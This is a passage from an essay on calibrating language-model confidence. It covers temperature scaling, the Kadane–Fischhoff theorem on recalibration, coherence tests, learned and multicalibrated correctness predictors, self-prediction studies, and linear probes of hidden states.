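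So the claim that the ordering is the model's needs to be qualified. The model's logits contain information about both the top answer's lead and how the remaining probability is spread over its rivals. T determines how much each of these counts, so different temperatures can produce different orderings. Still, everything that distinguishes one question from another comes from the model, and the calibrator adds one number that is the same for all of them. This claim is easier to defend than the stronger one that the ordering at T = 1 is the model's real one, which one might support by noting that training normally uses that temperature.

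Even the weaker claim fails when developers use different temperatures for different subjects, which they often have good reason to do. For one model with 7 billion parameters, Shen found that the best temperature was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. At these temperatures, a stated confidence of 80% in a science answer rises to 81%, and a stated confidence of 90% in a TruthfulQA answer drops to 56%. The model stated higher confidence in the TruthfulQA answer, but the calibrator reversed the order because its makers knew which test each question came from. The model's score does not contain that information, so in this case part of the ordering comes from the calibrator.

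### Moving the temperature into the weights

In a typical language model, the logits come from multiplying the final hidden state h by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplication allows the temperature to move:

(W/T)h = (Wh)/T

Developers who divide every number in W by 2.5 therefore get the same 62% without any calibrator. (If the model also uses W to read tokens in, they need to make a separate copy first.) Guo and colleagues' implementation is close to this. They insert a step that multiplies the logits by 1/T just before the softmax, keep T at 1 during training and fit it afterwards.

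This is a problem for anyone who thinks that an uncertainty is the model's own if it is in the weights. A calibrator built in as an extra layer could be identified and excluded, but the division leaves no separate part, only a matrix with smaller numbers in it. Conversely, one can write any trained model's matrix as 2.5 times a smaller matrix and call the 2.5 an external calibrator. The function from questions to probabilities is the same in every case, so whether the correction counts as inside or outside the model depends on how an engineer chooses to write it down.

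Changing the matrix has one effect that the external calibrator does not have. The model uses W to choose every token it writes, so all its sampling becomes more random. It would now answer B in 62% of attempts instead of 95%. Suppose the model writes a 20-token explanation and the most likely token has a probability of 0.95 at every step. The chance that it picks the most likely token all 20 times is about 36%. If each of those probabilities falls to 0.62, the chance is less than 0.01%, and the explanation will probably contain several odd words. The text stays the same only if the model always picks the most likely token.

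The effect on whole texts can also be hard to predict. Mattei and Loureiro describe a toy model that generates two-token texts. Over part of the temperature range, raising the temperature makes these texts less varied, because it makes one first token more common, and the second token is nearly certain after it.

The 62% now affects what the model does, which is a reason to call it the model's own, but it doesn't affect the model in the way a credence would. A student who is 62% sure of B and wants to pass the exam will answer B every time. The altered model answers A, C and D about one time in eight each. It is acting randomly, which is different from taking its uncertainty into account. The developers can also cancel the effect by setting the sampling temperature to 0.4, because 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. The model then writes exactly as it did before, even though the correction is still in its weights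 and anyone who applies the softmax to its logits will still read 62%.

### Does a credence include its scale?

Crediting the model with the ordering and temperature scaling with the scale seems generous to the model, since the ordering separates good answers from bad ones. But an ordering may not be enough for a credence, because credences guide choices, and choices often depend on the actual number.

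Suppose looking up the drug counts as a loss of one point, a wrong answer counts as a loss of ten, and the reference book is always right. If the student is 95% sure of B, the expected loss from not checking is half a point, so it is better not to check. At 62% sure, the expected loss is 3.8 points, and checking is clearly worthwhile. If the student knows only that the pharmacology answer is less certain than the aspirin answer, they know which to check first but not whether to check either. Two agents could rank all their answers identically even if one looks up every answer and the other looks up none.

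For each model, Shen chose a confidence cut-off meant to keep errors on the science questions to 20%, then applied it to TruthfulQA. Gemma3-12B exceeded the limit there by 12.6 percentage points. With a separate temperature for each test, the excess fell to 0.9 points, and the share of answers accepted fell from 99.4% to 34.8%. Rescaling therefore changed whether most answers were accepted, although it could not change their ranking within either test. It did not help Llama3.1-8B, which stayed about 30 points over the limit because its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

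In Savage's theory, an agent's ordering determines the scale only because the agent compares many more things than its own answers. If it prefers a bet on B to a bet on an event with a 61% chance, but prefers a bet on an event with a 63% chance to a bet on B, its credence in B must be about 0.62. The ordering that temperature scaling preserves includes only the model's own answers, not events with known chances, so it is compatible with infinitely many scales. Asking the model to choose between a bet on its answer and a bet on a lottery would provide the missing comparisons.

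I think this objection is right that a credence requires more than an ordering of answers, but it doesn't follow that the model's real credence is the raw 0.95. In Shen's study, the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to a stated confidence that hardly changed. The stated confidence looks more like a habit of phrasing than an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

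The model's behavior could show which confidence scale, if any, is its own. If it declines to look up the drug exactly when someone 95% sure would decline, then 0.95 is the better candidate for its credence, and the calibrator has corrected a mistake that the model is still making. If it acts like someone who is 62% sure, the calibrator has found a scale that the model was already using. Some evidence supports this second possibility, since temperature-scaled probabilities can predict a model's decisions to abstain better than raw ones do, though the corrected numbers would also have to fit together as probabilities. If the model's choices follow neither number, it may rank its answers without having any definite credence in them.

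## Can a corrected probability still express the original judge's belief?

Psychologists were measuring and correcting people's confidence long before language models existed. In one common kind of study, people answer many questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and say how sure they are of each answer. Researchers then check how often the answers at each level of confidence were right. Confidence and accuracy often differ, and the results could be used as a conversion table. If a doctor is right about only 62% of the diagnoses she is 95% sure of, her colleagues could read her 95% as 62%.

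Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, proved that recalibrating a coherent judge's probabilities can't be just a change of units, like converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. If it were, the 62% would still express the doctor's belief.

### The theorem

Write f for the conversion table, so that f(0.95) = 0.62. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The correction depends only on the number, so f treats every event to which the doctor gives 95% in the same way.
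- Her original probabilities are coherent. In particular, the probabilities of events that exclude each other add up, and they total 1 if one of the events must happen.
- The corrected probabilities are coherent too.
- For any whole number n, she can name n events that exclude each other and that she considers equally likely, one of which must happen.

The doctor can easily find equally likely events by thinking of some quantity as varying continuously, such as tomorrow's temperature at noon, and cutting its range into n intervals of equal probability. The events needn't concern her patients, because f applies to every probability she gives.

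She gives each of the n events a probability of 1/n, and f turns each of these into f(1/n). The corrected probabilities must total 1, so

n × f(1/n) = 1, and therefore f(1/n) = 1/n

Now take the event that one of the first k intervals contains the temperature. Her probability for it is k/n, which f turns into f(k/n). Since the corrected probabilities must also add up,

f(k/n) = k × f(1/n) = k/n

So f leaves every fraction unchanged, and the doctor's 95%, which is 19/20, has to stay 95%. If f never falls as the original number rises, it can't change the numbers between the fractions either.

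Suppose a weather forecaster predicts rain too often. Changing an 80% chance of rain to 70%, and the matching 20% chance of a dry day to 30%, may well improve the forecasts. But if the same correction changes every 20% to 30%, five mutually exclusive outcomes with a 20% chance each end up with a total probability of 150%.

### What real corrections give up

The forecaster's colleagues can avoid this by correcting only forecasts of rain, but then the correction no longer depends on the number alone. Corrections to overconfident estimates of quantities must also depend on more than the number. Someone who gives a range a 50% chance of containing the right value also gives a 50% chance to the values outside it. If the range is too narrow, the first probability should go down and the second should go up, and no function of the number alone can do both.

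The calibrator in the student's app has a similar problem. One version used Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −1, which turns 0.95 into 0.62. If the developers also applied it to the 0.05 probability that B is wrong, they would get 0.08, for a total of only 0.70. In practice, they correct the probability that the chosen answer is right and assign the remaining 0.38 to its being wrong. The corrected numbers then add up to 1, but only because the calibrator treats "the chosen answer is right" differently from other events.

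Kadane and Fischhoff think that corrected probabilities must be coherent because they are frequencies, but this doesn't seem to follow, since a calibration curve pools different questions. Suppose a judge answers 100 questions with two options, giving each option 50%, and 100 questions with three options, giving the favourite 50% and the others 25% each. The favourites on the three-option questions are right 40 times. The judge has given 50% to 300 options, of which 140 are correct, so the curve corrects 50% to 47%. The corrected probabilities for a two-option question therefore add up to about 93% instead of 100%.

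If one accepts the other assumptions, as Kadane and Fischhoff do, a global correction can work only if the judge's original numbers weren't coherent probabilities. They were "numeric responses elicited on probability-like scales", and answering 95% doesn't commit the judge to what a probability of 95% would imply. There is independent evidence that people often respond this way. They tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, perhaps because they expect to get about 70% right and keep their answers near that. An answer of 80% then corresponds to different levels of accuracy on different tests, so no single conversion table is right for all of them.

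Even professional forecasters sometimes give incoherent probabilities. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, studied a European Central Bank survey in which forecasters divide 100% among ranges of future inflation, growth and unemployment. They discarded about 5% of the forecasts because the probabilities didn't total 100%.

Still, a calibrator's success doesn't prove that the original probabilities were incoherent. A judge can have coherent but misinformed beliefs, and a correction that uses more than the stated probability can improve on them. The corrected probabilities then express different beliefs from the judge's.

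### The answer depends on how one divides the question

The theorem does not apply to temperature scaling, because an option's corrected probability depends on how the model spreads the rest of its probability. The corrected probabilities always total 1, but they can change with how the options are grouped. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5 and B and C 0.25 each, and developers apply a temperature of 2. A's corrected probability is about 0.41 if B and C are separate options, but 0.5 if they are merged into "not A" before scaling.

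| Options | Raw probabilities | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.414, 0.293, 0.293 |
| A, not A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Merging B and C doesn't change A's raw probability, but it raises A's corrected probability from 0.414 to 0.5. If developers instead split "not A" into m equally likely options, the corrected probability of A is 1/(1 + √m), which is 0.25 for nine options and approaches zero as m grows. The app's 62% for B came from a temperature of 2.5 with A, C and D as separate options. If the developers merged those three into "not B" before applying the same temperature, the app would show 76%.

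Han and Budescu's correction for human forecasters also depends on how many ranges the questionnaire offers. In early 2001, one forecaster gave a 65% chance that inflation would fall in one of the five lowest of nine ranges. The correction setting that worked best in hindsight lowered this to 40% and reduced the error of the whole forecast from 0.112 to 0.062 on a version of the Brier score. For part of 2009, the questionnaire offered 14 ranges. With the same setting, the formula would then have turned 65% into 36%, even if the forecaster had given the five extra ranges no probability.

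A credence in B shouldn't depend on whether someone lists the alternatives separately. The app's 62% is therefore at best a probability for B as one of four listed options, and the person who wrote the question helped determine that figure.

### Do models' own numbers fit together?

If a model's raw numbers are only responses on a probability-like scale, correcting them may still recover a belief behind them, as a listener learns what a friend means by "definitely". Consistency tests can help settle whether the numbers are only such responses. Kadane and Fischhoff noted that studies of human calibration rarely included such tests. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* introduces a set of them for language models, called CoherenceBench in its conference abstract.

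The main experiments used a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 1,500 short factual questions and grouped responses with the same meaning. They then measured the model's confidence in each answer by its stated probability, by P(True), and by the share of responses that agreed with it. Only one answer can be correct, so the confidences in different answers to a question should total 1. The total differed from 1 by an average of 5.1 for stated probabilities and 4.1 for P(True), and the model was often almost certain of several incompatible answers. The response shares met this requirement only because they total 1 by definition.

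Recalibrating each confidence score based only on its value can't repair probabilities that total more than 100% across incompatible answers. Suppose a calibrator lowers every near-certain answer to 20%. If the model was nearly certain of six incompatible answers to a question, their probabilities still total 120%. The constant function that returns 0.7 for every answer has the same fault, since it would give two incompatible answers a total of 140%.

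Another test used questions that take two steps, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The researchers argue that someone who is 80% sure of the answer should be at least as sure after learning who the director was, because only the easier step remains. When confidence was measured by agreement between responses, the model violated this rule on 31% of questions. The rate was only about 5% with the other two measures, but mainly because they were almost always close to 100%.

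The 31% figure probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose the model wrongly identifies Steven Spielberg as the film's director and has high confidence about where he was born. When the researchers ask about the real director, whom the model has learned little about, its confidence should fall, and that fall is coherent given the factual mistake. With 16 responses per question, chance will also produce some violations.

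*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* describes these measures as apparently well calibrated, but its results don't support that. The average calibration error, computed by squaring the gaps before averaging them, was 0.25 for agreement between responses and at least 0.70 for the other two. The constant function is better evidence that calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. The paper also reports that interventions that improved calibration left incoherence unchanged, but this is only partly true. Telling an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. It also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence in two-step questions and the product of its confidences in the steps, from 0.244 to 0.144. The model's sensitivity to paraphrase barely changed.

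Developers can also train for coherence directly. An agent that is 70% sure of B and 70% sure of C should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if B is correct, and another 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if C is correct. It would spend $1.40 and get back at most a dollar, because B and C can't both be correct. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, trained a model with a penalty for being open to Dutch books, and this improved its coherence more than training on the Brier score did.

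The Qwen model's stated confidence and P(True) seem to fit Kadane and Fischhoff's description of responses on a probability-like scale. Correcting these numbers doesn't overwrite a coherent credence, but it may not reveal one either. The strongest models may differ, since Smolin and Wilder found that these models' stated probabilities predicted many of their decisions.

### Correcting oneself and being corrected

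Suppose two doctors, Clara and David, are each 95% sure of a diagnosis, and each has been right in 62% of such cases. Clara studies her record and lowers her confidence to 62%. David never sees his, but the hospital's software changes his 95% to 62% in the patient's file. Han and Budescu describe their method as not involving the judge, so it resembles the software.

Both files now show 62%, but Clara orders another test, warns the patient that she may be wrong, and takes the other possible diagnoses more seriously, while David does none of this. The 62% in his file may still express someone else's belief. A colleague who knows David's record and hears him say 95% can reasonably treat his statement as evidence and be 62% sure of the diagnosis.

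The colleague is treating David as a thermometer. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, White (2009) asked whether people should treat themselves the same way. Philosophers call David's record higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has judged the other evidence. White discusses, without quite endorsing, a rule that a person's credence in a conclusion should equal the reliability they would have expected of themselves beforehand.

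The word "beforehand" rules out defending a conclusion with the reasoning that is in doubt. *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield 2015) describes a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then learns that pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. An overconfident pilot might reply that there is enough fuel, so this must be one of the times when the calculation is right, but that reply relies on the calculation in doubt.

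Much like the app's external calibrator, White's rule takes the answer as given and sets confidence in it from a record of reliability. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, object that this ignores whether the conclusion was a good one. In their example, two doctors study the same data, which support dose B. Anton concludes B and Anna concludes A, and both learn that doctors in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under White's rule, each would be 60% confident in their own conclusion, and Anna would count as no less rational than Anton. Sliwa and Horowitz propose that both should be 60% confident in B, because the evidence favours B.

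The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* replies that Anna can't follow this advice, because she doesn't know that she misread the evidence. Schoenfield rejects both rules, White's because it makes rationality too easy to achieve and the alternative because it lacks a good motivation. The objection to White's rule is less serious for the app, since its developers want accurate numbers and don't need the model to be rational. But it does point to an advantage of self-correction. Once Clara learns that she is often wrong, she can recheck the test results and change her diagnosis, whereas the software can only make David's diagnosis look less certain.

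The encyclopedia entry defends a rule by the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush that makes the calibration curve part of a person's own reasoning:

credence in q, given that (my credence in q is x, and q has an objective probability of y when my credence in q is x) = y

With x = 0.95 and y = 0.62, Clara's new credence is 0.62, the same number the software wrote in David's file. Her medical evidence still affects this credence, because it led her to the 0.95 that she looks up on the curve.

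This doesn't conflict with Kadane and Fischhoff's theorem, even though Clara could be coherent both before and after. Roush's curve is specific to one proposition and one person, so the correction doesn't depend on the number alone. Clara also revises by conditionalization, which means she replaces her probability for each proposition with the one she already gave it on the assumption that the new evidence was true. Her credences in the other diagnoses, and in whether the treatment will work, change along with her credence in this one, whereas the software changes a single number.

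Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated, which seems to imply that such a forecaster must dismiss a bad record as bad luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Roush's approach avoids this problem by representing reliability with a separate function, which a person can be uncertain about and learn about. Roush's *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (2017) extends the rule to uncertain evidence about reliability. If Clara is 80% sure that the record applies to this case, and otherwise thinks her 95% is accurate, her credence should be 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.95, or about 0.69.

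However, a corrected number isn't necessarily Clara's credence just because she made the correction herself. Suppose she habitually writes 62% when she feels 95% sure, but still skips the extra test and treats the patient as if the diagnosis were almost certain. Her correction then changes the number she reports but not her belief, just as the software's correction does for David.

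## Whose knowledge does a learned calibrator add?

The hospital's software used only the 95% confidence David gave each diagnosis. It could do better if it also used the patient's file, because David may be right far more often about rashes than about chest pain. Developers can likewise give a calibrator information besides the model's confidence score, such as the question, the text of the answer, the topic, or a record of the model's past errors. This can improve discrimination as well as calibration, because the calibrator can assign different confidence to two answers that the model scored the same.

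### Correcting by topic

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and gets 95 of 100 geography questions and 65 of 100 chemistry questions right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and no function of that confidence alone could improve it. A calibrator that also sees the topic can return 0.95 for geography and 0.65 for chemistry.

| | Geography | Chemistry | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
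|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| After the calibrator | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.1375 |

The 160 correct and 40 incorrect answers make 6,400 pairs. After the correction, the correct answer has higher confidence in 3,325 pairs and the two answers tie in 2,750, which gives the AUROC of 0.73. Someone with time to check 100 answers can now find 35 of the 40 errors by checking the chemistry answers, whereas a random 100 would contain about 20.

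The model's 0.8 contributes nothing to this improvement, because the calibrator would return the same numbers without it. The network can presumably distinguish chemistry from geography, but the calibrator adds the link between topic and error rate, which somebody found by grading 200 answers. This is knowledge about the model, just as a teacher may know that a student is weak in chemistry when the student doesn't know it.

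Real differences between topics can be larger. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is underconfident about state capitals and overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis, while its average confidence looks fine. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) uses "grouping loss" for the error that remains after ordinary calibration because of such differences between subgroups. In the earlier example, the grouping loss is 0.15², or 0.0225, which equals the drop in the Brier score.

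A question can belong to several groups at once, such as chemistry questions and high-school questions. Multicalibration aims for calibration within every group on a chosen list. One common procedure compares confidence with accuracy for the answers at each confidence level in each group. It finds the group and confidence level where the squared gap, weighted by the share of answers affected, is largest, and replaces the confidence of those answers with their accuracy. It repeats this until no group has a large error.

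In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) applied this to Qwen3-8B's P(True) scores. On MMLU, a single correction for all answers lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.137. Correcting by topic lowered it to 0.127, and correcting by features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed doubt, lowered it to 0.113. Most of the improvement came from the single correction. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, topics worked better than reasoning features.

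The reasoning features exposed errors that topics had hidden. Among computer-security answers with a topic-corrected confidence of 70–80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy 74.7%. But when the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning, it was right only 50% of the time, and otherwise it was right 90.6% of the time. (The groups were small, at about 34 and 53 answers.)

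In this case, some of the added information comes from the model, since it wrote the text in which it hesitated. But another language model had to label the hesitation, and graded answers were needed to determine how it related to accuracy. The P(True) scores don't show that Qwen ignored its own doubts, because Fedorova and colleagues obtained them in a separate call that showed the model only the question and its final answer, not its earlier reasoning.

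### Judging the answer

A calibrator can also be a language model itself. Developers collect graded question-answer pairs and train the calibrator to give a high probability to a token meaning "correct" when the answer is right and to one meaning "incorrect" when it is wrong.

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained such a calibrator on 32,419 answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. It usually also receives the names of the model and the test, but never the model's token probabilities or hidden states. On 1,953 answers to new questions, the models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.610 and an ECE of 0.299. Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.034 and left the AUROC unchanged. The learned calibrator raised the AUROC to 0.863, with an ECE of 0.107. It was less well calibrated than Platt scaling but much better at separating right answers from wrong ones,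 and it had a better Brier score (0.164 against 0.232).

Recognising hard questions may explain part of Pinocchio's advantage, but not all of it. On 397 questions that some models got right and others wrong, it tended to score the right answers higher, with an average AUROC of 0.726 within each question. When Hayes and colleagues attached one model's answer to another model's name, the scores still tracked whether the answer was correct. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" made little difference.

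The calibrator also worked on thirteen models it had not been trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.814. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, came out after the training. The calibrator can't have learned the particular weaknesses of a model that didn't exist yet, so much of what it adds must be knowledge of the subjects, or of how wrong answers tend to look. Its confidence values transferred less well than its ranking of answers. On four of the new models the ECE was 0.259, and Platt scaling on 100 graded answers reduced it to 0.076.

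If the student's app used this calibrator, the student would see something like a second opinion. A pharmacist who reads the model's answer and says it is probably wrong is expressing their own doubt, even if the model turns out to be uncertain too.

### Do models predict their own errors best?

A model might be its own best calibrator if its internal states carry information about its answers that no outside observer could recover. Researchers call this privileged access. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested for it by having models predict their own and each other's errors.

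They collected full written responses to MMLU questions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, and a judge model with the answer key graded them. They then trained each model on roughly 10,000 graded examples to say whether an answer was correct, using the probability of the token "yes" as the confidence. Each model learned to predict both its own results and the other's. In one version it was given the question and the response, and in the other it was given only the question and predicted whether the named model would get it right. The researchers tested all the predictors on about 3,500 further questions.

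| Predictor | Whose answers | AUROC, answer hidden | ECE, answer hidden | AUROC, answer shown | ECE, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | its own | 0.763 | 0.029 | 0.838 | 0.025 |
| Llama | Qwen's | 0.732 | 0.027 | 0.784 | 0.025 |
| Qwen | Llama's | 0.753 | 0.028 | 0.875 | 0.029 |
| Llama | its own | 0.747 | 0.028 | 0.788 | 0.029 |

When the answer was shown, Qwen predicted Llama's errors much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since it got 83.5% of the questions right and Llama got 78.3%. When the answer was hidden, the two models predicted Llama's results about equally well, because there was nothing to check. The ECE was at most 0.029 in every case, so training on graded answers produced good calibration whether or not the predictor was judging itself.

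The paper's main text emphasises a different figure. With the answer hidden, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen with 78.2%. The AUROC is more informative than these accuracies, which are little evidence of self-knowledge. Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so predicting success on every question would have scored about the same.

The AUROC figures offer weak evidence of self-knowledge. With the answer hidden, Qwen beat Llama by 0.031 on Qwen's questions but by only 0.006 on Llama's, as one would expect if each model had a small advantage in predicting itself. The evidence is weak because, with this many test questions, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.01. With the answer shown, the pattern reversed, and Qwen led by 0.054 on its own answers and 0.087 on Llama's.

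A likely reason for the reversal is that whatever led a model to a wrong answer also leads it to approve that answer when grading. A second experiment, which involved no training, fits this explanation. Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.794 when judging its own answers and between 0.819 and 0.844 when judging those of four other models. Across all five models, self-prediction had no consistent advantage, and the stronger models were generally the best predictors.

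Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness, and that predicting it is a skill that carries over from one model to another. They trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models and called the result a Generalized Correctness Model. Its average AUROC on MMLU was 0.866, compared with 0.825 for predictors each trained on a single model's answers. It also predicted Qwen3-8B's own errors better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's graded answers (0.867 against 0.835), although it had seen eight times as many graded answers.

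They also measured what each kind of input contributes. A predictor trained on Llama3.1-8B's record had an AUROC of 0.735 when given only the question, 0.810 when also given the chosen option, and 0.857 when given the whole response. The first figure reflects which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. Adding the option lets the predictor use its own knowledge of the right answer, and adding the rest of the response lets it use the model's wording and explanation. When the general predictor was given the question and option, hiding the model's name lowered its AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so its performance depended little on knowing which model had answered.

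### What the comparison leaves open

Both models in the test learn from the same records, so if the one being predicted does no better than the other, it probably isn't using private information. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the same test to models learning to predict their own behaviour and also found no advantage for self-prediction.

The result is good evidence that developers lose little by using an outside calibrator on tests like MMLU, but much weaker evidence that models have no uncertainty of their own. Two students who learned from the same textbook will find many of the same questions hard, and each could predict the other's mistakes by noticing their own doubts. Neither would have an advantage in predicting their own results, yet both would be uncertain. Qwen and Llama learned from similar kinds of text, so each may likewise have its own uncertainty even if the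 other can infer it.

Knowing one's own state is also different from knowing whether one is right. If a model has learned a false dose for a drug as firmly as it has learned the true ones, even perfect access to its internal states would not reveal the mistake. Privileged access might therefore help a model predict what it will do without helping it predict its errors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers some support for this, finding that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by other models, including stronger ones.

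The design could also miss private information. The grading prompt differs from the one the model originally answered, so the model's hidden states are not quite the same, and the model may not be able to turn what they contain into a "yes" or "no". Averaging over a whole test can also hide an advantage, because there is little room for one on questions that are easy for both models or hard for both. *Masked by Consensus* (2026), which used probes on hidden states, also found little or no advantage on full test sets, and then examined the questions where models differ.

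### Errors that follow no known topic

A developer who corrects by topic has to choose the topics, and a model's errors may not follow them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for groups of questions on which a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident, without naming any groups in advance. For each input x they wanted to estimate

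δ(x) = chance that the answer is correct − model's confidence

so that a negative value means overconfidence. A single answer is only right or wrong, so it says little about δ(x). They therefore trained a small network to place inputs with similar errors close together, and averaged the errors of each input's neighbours. A penalty stopped the network from isolating single examples, which would have let it memorise chance errors.

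They applied the method to all 48 combinations of twelve base models and four datasets. In 18 of them, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and these regions contained 41% of the test examples on average. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, the difference was 0.124. When the researchers shuffled the labels for right and wrong answers and repeated the whole procedure, the difference fell to 0.025, so chance explains only a small part of the original result. In several model families, the errors varied more between regions in the larger models.

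One global correction works poorly in such cases. If a model is overconfident in one region and underconfident in another, a function that lowers a given score improves calibration in the first but worsens it in the second. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration over all the data, but often made it worse where it had been good. Adjusting each answer's confidence by its estimated local error reduced miscalibration in both the overconfident and underconfident regions without harming calibration in the well-calibrated one. Its advantage over isotonic regression was largest where the errors varied most between inputs.

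This correction draws partly on the model itself, because the small network's input is the model's final-layer hidden state. The model's states therefore contain enough information to separate the regions, even though its confidence does not reflect the difference. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar averaged over neighbours in the original hidden states, without the trained network, they mostly found a general overconfidence. Finding the regions required graded answers as well as hidden states. The states may also only indicate what the question is about, which the calibrator could have learned from the text, so using them doesn't by itself make the corrected confidence the model's own.

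## Does a probe read a model's confidence or compute its own?

Like Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method, every probe that predicts correctness uses the model's hidden states and a set of graded answers. Suppose the developers of the student's app replace their calibrator with a probe, and it also returns 0.62 for answer B. The model may have formed an estimate of its chance of being correct, which the probe reads. Or the model may have formed no estimate, and the probe computed one from other information in the hidden state.

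### How a probe gets its number

The most common probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

chance that the answer is correct = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b)

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the hidden state, usually a few thousand of them, and σ converts log-odds into a probability as before. Training leaves the model alone and chooses the weights that minimise

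average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened) + penalty × sum of squared weights

The first part is the loss developers use to fit a temperature. The penalty keeps the weights small, so the probe relies less on chance patterns.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models solve 100 competition mathematics problems, recorded the hidden state at the last token of each solution, and fitted probes at several layers to predict whether the solution was correct. On 200 new problems, the best probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.953, against 0.721 for P(True) and 0.674 for stated confidence. When asked to rate its confidence out of 5, the model gave its wrong solutions 4.55 on average and its correct ones 4.87. Probes for four other models had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.85. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their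 own errors but express confidence anyway.

The problem with this conclusion is that the labels "correct" and "incorrect" come from an answer key, not from the model. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 when a question names a rare drug and 0 otherwise, and the model gets 90 of 100 questions about common drugs right but 50 of 100 about rare ones. The best probe that uses only this number has b = 2.2 and a weight of −2.2, so it returns 0.9 for common drugs (σ(2.2)) and 0.5 for rare ones (σ(0)). It is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.74.

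A probe could return the same numbers for two models that use rarity differently. One model may represent how rare a drug's name is only because rare names affect which words are likely to come next. In that case, only the probe links rarity to error. In the other model, one layer might turn rarity into a state of doubt that later layers use to determine whether the model looks the drug up.

Levinstein and Herrmann add in *Still no lie detector for language models* that even if a probe has found something belief-like, its probabilities need not be the model's credences. Training penalises the probe, but not the model, for inaccurate probabilities. The answer key determines the scale of the probabilities, as it does in temperature scaling, but with a probe it also determines which of the many possible orderings of the answers to use.

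### Chance patterns and powerful probes

A linear probe with several thousand weights can nearly always fit 100 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore test probes on new questions, and they need to do the same for every later step of the analysis. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) gives an example from medical questions. Removing three of 4,096 directions cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% when the researchers found the directions and tested their removal on the same data. Removing them made almost no difference when the researchers found the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other, so the first result is not good evidence that the information was in those three directions.

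Another control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter version, in which each word gets a random label that a probe can learn only by memorising words. They judge the probe by how much better it scores on the real task than on the random one. Shuffling labels can matter even when researchers think they know the chance rate. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained probes to pick the best of several candidate answers, where guessing would succeed 28% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels succeeded 33–42% of the time, for reasons Kirin could not find. At one early layer, the probe trained on real labels beat the one trained on shuffled labels by only 6 percentage points.

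Researchers also limit how powerful the probe is, because the hidden states contain much of the question and answer, and a large enough network could use them to evaluate the answer itself, as a separate language model can. A linear probe can't do much computation, but it can miss information that is present in a more complicated form. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that linear probes were near chance at predicting a reasoning model's final answer from the middle of its reasoning, while probes that could use all the tokens so far succeeded. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. A linear probe can also succeed without reading an existing estimate, as the rare-drug probe did by supplying the link between rarity and error itself.

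### Could a reader of the text do as well?

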